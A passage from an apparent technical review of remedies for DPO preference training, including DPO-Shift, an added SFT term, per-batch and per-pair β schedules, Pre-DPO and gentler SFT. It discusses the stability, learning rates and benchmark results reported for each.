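| DPO with an SFT term | −log σ(β(c − r)) − α · L⁺ | Adds αk/T to the loss |

Here L⁺ is the chosen response's average log-probability per token and T is its number of tokens. λ, f and α are new constants to tune. All three remedies change the direction of the step, so Adam doesn't cancel them.

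Pal and colleagues introduced DPO-Positive in *Smaug*, the paper that reported falling probabilities for chosen responses when the two responses in a pair were nearly identical. Its loss is the same as DPO's while the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model. When the chosen response is less likely than that, its log-probability gets a weight of 1 + λ, and the rejected response's keeps a weight of 1. With λ = 0.25, the rejected response then has 80% of the chosen response's weight, the same ratio as in the stable REDI run.

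DPO-Shift applies such a ratio from the first step, with f between 0 and 1. The cost is a slower-growing margin. Take a pair whose chosen gradient has norm 1, whose rejected gradient has norm 2, and whose inner product is 1.5. Per unit of step size, the changes in nats are:

| f | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (DPO) | −0.50 | −2.50 | +2.00 |
| 0.9 | −0.35 | −2.10 | +1.75 |
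| 0.67 | 0.00 | −1.17 | +1.17 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.50 | +0.75 |

Keeping the chosen response's probability steady reduces the margin gained per step by about 40%, so the model needs larger steps, or more of them, to reach the same margin.

*DPO-Shift* proves this trade-off for a single gradient step and checks its conditions on UltraFeedback with an SFT version of Llama 3 8B. For 71% of the test pairs, the two gradients overlapped in such a way that a lower f would keep the chosen response's probability higher. A lower f would make the margin grow more slowly for 82% of the pairs.

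The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B for one epoch at a learning rate of 6e-7. With f = 0.95, tokens in the chosen responses were typically about four times as likely as after plain DPO. But this didn't produce better conversations on MT-Bench, where the f = 0.95 model scored 6.44 against DPO's 6.51 for Llama and the two tied at 6.88 for Qwen. Across both models and all the fixed and changing schedules for f, 10 of 32 DPO-Shift models beat plain DPO. DPO-Shift did better in a second test, but the judge in that test also saw the dataset's answer and rated how close each response came to it, which favours any method that raises the probability of chosen responses.

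A failed run at f = 1.05 gives better evidence about stability. At the same learning rate, Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text. When f is above 1, the loss falls if both log-probabilities fall together. At f = 1.05, a drop of 100 nats in both lowers the loss as much as 5 extra nats of margin would. A 5% change in the balance between the responses was therefore enough to break a run at an ordinary learning rate. The opposite test, raising the learning rate at f = 0.95 until the run breaks, is missing.

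### Adding an SFT term

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, added the SFT term to DPO for reasoning tasks. They had Llama 2 70B Chat write 20 to 30 solutions per problem and paired correct ones with incorrect ones. They used α = 1, β = 0.1 on GSM8K and a learning rate of 7e-7. The table gives accuracy after one round:

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge (science) | MATH |
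| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

Running SFT before DPO was not a substitute for the added term. The DPO stage lost about half of SFT's gain on GSM8K and all of it on MATH, which suggests that training has to keep raising the probability of the chosen response while it lowers that of the rejected one. This fits the log-probabilities on GSM8K, where the chosen solutions became less likely during plain DPO but more likely with the added term. SFT alone raised the probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the chosen ones.

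The combination helps more on some tasks than on others. It beat both SFT and DPO by a wide margin on GSM8K, but on MATH, SFT alone accounts for 4.3 of the 5.2 points gained.

The experiments used a single learning rate, 7e-7, which may have been too high for plain DPO. Runs could last 5,000 steps, which allows AdamW about three times as much total movement as in Tülu 3 8B. A lower rate might have closed some of the gap, or the SFT term might have made 7e-7 workable. Sweeping the rate for both losses would settle this.

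The relative strength of the SFT term also depends on response length, because the DPO part sums over tokens and the SFT part averages over them. For a 100-token solution, DPO starts with a weight of 0.05 on every token, and the SFT term adds 0.01 to the chosen ones. The rejected response's weight is then 83% of the chosen one's. At 1,000 tokens it is 98%, so α = 1 does little to protect long reasoning at first. In length-normalized DPO with β = 5, it would be 71% at any length.

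The SFT term gains influence as training proceeds, because DPO's pull weakens while the SFT term's pull does not. In the 100-token example, the two pulls on the chosen response are equal when the margin reaches about 22 nats. After that, the model mostly learns to imitate the chosen responses. This helps if those responses are correct solutions. If they are only the better of two mediocre answers, the SFT term keeps the model likely to produce text that an ideal model would abandon. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test tasks without a clear best answer, and that the term may not be needed when the responses come from other models.

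Results from other groups are mixed. Razin and colleagues found that an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering out pairs with similar hidden embeddings (high CHES scores) worked better. Wang and colleagues report that their attempts to combine SFT and DPO in one multi-objective stage failed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless recommends the term for reasoning and shows how to add it with a single option, `rpo_alpha=1.0`, in Hugging Face's training library.

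### Setting beta by batch or by pair

A second group of remedies leaves the balance between the responses alone and changes β as training goes on. β-DPO, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses one β for each batch:

β = β₀ · [1 + a · (m − m₀)]

Here m is the batch's average margin multiplied by β₀, m₀ is a running average of m, and a is a constant. A batch with unusually large margins gets a higher β, on the theory that the responses in such pairs differ obviously in quality and the model has little left to learn from them.

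Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) dispute that theory in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*. In one of their examples, a pair had a very large margin, but its label was probably wrong because the chosen response to a question about the singer Bessie Smith was little more than a list of links. They also object that the rule depends on how many pairs a GPU processes at once.

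Their own method, ε-DPO, sets β for each pair. It estimates what the model would look like with a slightly lower or higher β by moving its logits a little away from the reference model's logits or towards them:

logits for β/(1 + ε) ≈ (1 + ε) · current − ε · reference

logits for β/(1 − ε) ≈ (1 − ε) · current + ε · reference

If the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities grows steadily as β falls, the method uses the lower β for that pair. If the gap grows steadily as β rises, it uses the higher one. Otherwise it leaves β unchanged. The average β over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step. Estimating β needs no extra pass through the model, because DPO already computes both sets of logits.

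With ε = 0.01, a single step barely changes β, but the changes accumulate. If 60% of pairs in every batch get the lower value, 30% the higher and 10% neither, β falls by 0.3% per step and is about a quarter of its initial value after an epoch of 480 steps.

ε-DPO's rule mostly works in the opposite direction from β-DPO's. Pairs that got a higher β had smaller margins on average, so ε-DPO strengthens the gradient from pairs the model doesn't yet separate well. AdamW would cancel a factor of β common to all pairs, but not differences between pairs. LSC-DPO also lowers β as margins grow, though for the whole batch. All three papers report gains over DPO, so the gains alone can't show which direction is right.

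On Llama 3 8B Instruct, ε-DPO achieved a length-controlled win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.3% for DPO and 43.4% for β-DPO. On Mistral 7B Instruct, ε-DPO's win rate was 35.6%, compared with 26.8% for DPO, but its Arena-Hard score was only 17.2%, compared with 16.3% for DPO and 21.0% for SimPO.

These gains are hard to interpret because Lee and colleagues copied the DPO and β-DPO scores from earlier papers. For their own method, they started from the β that worked best for DPO and tried four learning rates and three values of ε. Evaluation software can also shift the scores. When Wang and colleagues re-evaluated the public SimPO checkpoints, they got better results than the original paper reported.

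A fairer comparison used Gemma 2 2B and Anthropic's dialogue data, and trained each method with a learning rate of 1e-6 and the same four values of β. The best ε-DPO model again beat the best DPO model. ε-DPO also achieved higher quality than TR-DPO, which periodically moves the reference model towards the current one, at the same KL divergence. But the search on UltraFeedback selected learning rates of 3e-7 for Mistral and 7e-7 for Llama, which are ordinary for DPO, so these results don't suggest that ε-DPO tolerates larger steps.

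### Setting beta from labels

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, choose each pair's β before training. A language model reads the two responses and rates, from 0 to 1, how large the difference in quality is and how confident it is that the label is right. The formula is

β = 0.03 + 0.27 · magnitude · confidence

A pair with a magnitude of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.5 gets β = 0.138. Pairs with clearer differences get a higher β, which strengthens their gradient at first but makes it fade sooner. Multiplying the loss by a fixed weight can't reproduce this effect.

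The default version takes ratings from three language models with three prompts each, or nine ratings for each of 59,960 pairs. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | Before | Random β | Default SP²DPO | Best SP²DPO | Best DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.8 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.0 | 39.4 | 41.0 | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.7 | – | – | 31.2 | 32.6 |
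| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.7 | 32.0 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 34.8 |

The ratings carry information, since the default version beat randomly assigned values on all three models with both results. But it never beat a single well-chosen β. The "best" column shows the top schedule for each model, chosen on the same benchmark from a set that included nine rater-prompt combinations. DPO had only three values of β (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5), which leaves out the low values that have often worked best on UltraFeedback.

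He and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid a β sweep for every model, and coming within a point of tuned DPO is a reasonable result for that purpose. The method replaces the sweep with about 540,000 ratings, which other teams could reuse, and requires choosing prompts, raters and limits for β. Every method used the same learning-rate schedule, so the experiment can't show whether this one makes step size less critical.

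### A reference model that has already seen the data

*Pre-DPO* changes the reference model instead of β. It first trains a model with DPO or SimPO, then uses that model as the reference for a second run, which starts again from the original SFT checkpoint and uses the same preference pairs.

Let Δ be the margin measured from the SFT checkpoint, and Δ₁ the margin that the first run reached on the same pair. The logistic factor in the second run is

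σ(β(Δ₁ − Δ))

In standard DPO, this factor starts at 0.5 for every pair. With β = 0.05, it now starts at 0.88 for a pair on which the first run gained 40 nats and at 0.27 for a pair on which it lost 20. The second run therefore concentrates on pairs that were learned in the first run. Pairs with wrong or unusual labels probably get less weight, but so do difficult pairs that might be worth learning.

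Across four models and both kinds of first run, Pre-DPO added an average of 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 on Arena-Hard. Extra training doesn't seem to explain the gain, since Llama 3.2 3B Instruct scored 36.3 after one epoch of DPO, 35.2 after two and 39.3 with Pre-DPO. However, a second epoch doubles the number of steps, and the paper lists no separately tuned learning rate for it.

Unusually, the paper also lists the best learning rate and β for every run:

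| Model | DPO | Pre-DPO after DPO | Pre-DPO after SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B, from base | 1e-6, 0.005 | 1e-6, 0.05 | 6e-7, 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 6e-7, 0.05 | 1e-6, 0.05 | 1e-6, 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, from base | 8e-7, 0.005 | 8e-7, 0.2 | 1e-6, 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 5e-7, 0.01 | 1e-6, 0.05 | 6e-7, 0.1 |

Pre-DPO's best learning rate was higher than DPO's in five of the eight comparisons, the same in two and lower in one. Five of Pre-DPO's eight best rates were 1e-6, the highest rate in the search, so the true optimum in those cases may be higher. This is a hint that the method allows larger steps, but the increases are at most twofold, and the best rate doesn't show how quickly scores fall on either side of it.

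The best β rose in seven of the eight comparisons, by a factor of up to 40. This is probably because the reference has already learned the preferences, so keeping the model near it with a high β no longer holds back learning. The higher β may make the higher learning rates usable.

### Better or more familiar responses

On-policy data should reduce the squeezing effect, because the model's own rejected responses are rarely very unlikely. It may also help by making the two responses in each pair closer in length. In *Pre-DPO*, the difference in length averaged 47% of the longer response's length in the original UltraFeedback pairs, but only 30% and 22% in pairs that Llama and Qwen generated. Length normalization addresses the same imbalance by changing the loss.

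The best DPO learning rates in the table are lower for the two Instruct models, which trained on their own responses (6e-7 against 1e-6 for Llama, and 5e-7 against 8e-7 for Qwen). This is evidence against the idea that on-policy pairs allow larger steps, but it is weak because the Instruct models also started from different checkpoints, which may explain the difference.

Kim and colleagues studied the effect of using better responses rather than more familiar ones. In their theoretical model, an answer is a single number and the language model is a bell curve over possible answers. Each pair consists of the best of K draws from the curve and another random draw. Let δ be the distance from the center of the curve to the ideal answer, in standard deviations. When δ is large, the curvature of the loss is about (δ² + 1)/2 times as large as with two random draws (five times at δ = 3), and the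 upper bound on the gradient also grows.

According to the theory, better responses speed up learning, but higher curvature usually calls for smaller steps. Gradient descent on a simple bowl-shaped loss diverges once the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, so five times the curvature cuts the highest stable rate to a fifth. AdamW rescales the steps, so this limit may not apply exactly. Even so, the theory is stronger evidence for more progress per step than for larger steps.

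In an experiment with a real language model, Kim and colleagues started from the Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint and replaced the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with the model's own best responses, as judged by a reward model. The resulting model won 52.7% of comparisons with a model trained on the original pairs. A second round, using new responses from the improved model, raised the win rate to 58.6%, though the second-round model had also received more training. Because the procedure replaces only the chosen responses, the experiment doesn't test whether familiar rejected responses prevent squeezing.

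### A lower learning rate for SFT

The last remedy changes SFT, the stage before DPO. The usual SFT loss has no effective penalty for moving away from the base model, so Wang and colleagues lowered the SFT learning rate from 2e-5 to 5e-6 for Llama 3 8B and to 1e-6 for Mistral 7B. They kept DPO's β at 0.01 and its learning rate at 5e-7.

The SFT checkpoints themselves improved by at most one point on AlpacaEval 2. Llama's score after DPO rose from 17.3 to 19.4, and Mistral's Arena-Hard score after DPO rose from 11.7 to 21.6. With SimPO, Llama gained 5 points on AlpacaEval 2, but Mistral fell from 22.6 to 14.9 on Arena-Hard. A checkpoint that suits DPO may therefore be a poor starting point for a loss without a reference model.

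Wang and colleagues also tested the reasoning behind the change by deriving two other SFT losses in which the penalty does affect the gradient. On AlpacaEval 2, both losses produced slightly weaker SFT checkpoints but better models after DPO, by 0.2 to 0.7 points for Llama and 1.6 to 2.1 for Mistral. These gains are small, but they fit the idea that SFT can move a model too far for DPO to work well afterwards. The squeezing effect could also explain them, since gentler SFT should leave a less peaked distribution.

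The SFT learning rate may not be the only difference in the main comparison, because the baselines were public checkpoints from the SimPO project, while Wang and colleagues trained the new models with their own software. The DPO rate also stayed the same throughout, so the results don't show that DPO could take larger steps after SFT at a lower rate. The ratio of the SFT rate to the DPO rate fell from 40 to 10 for Llama and from 40 to 2 for Mistral, but only because the SFT rate was reduced.
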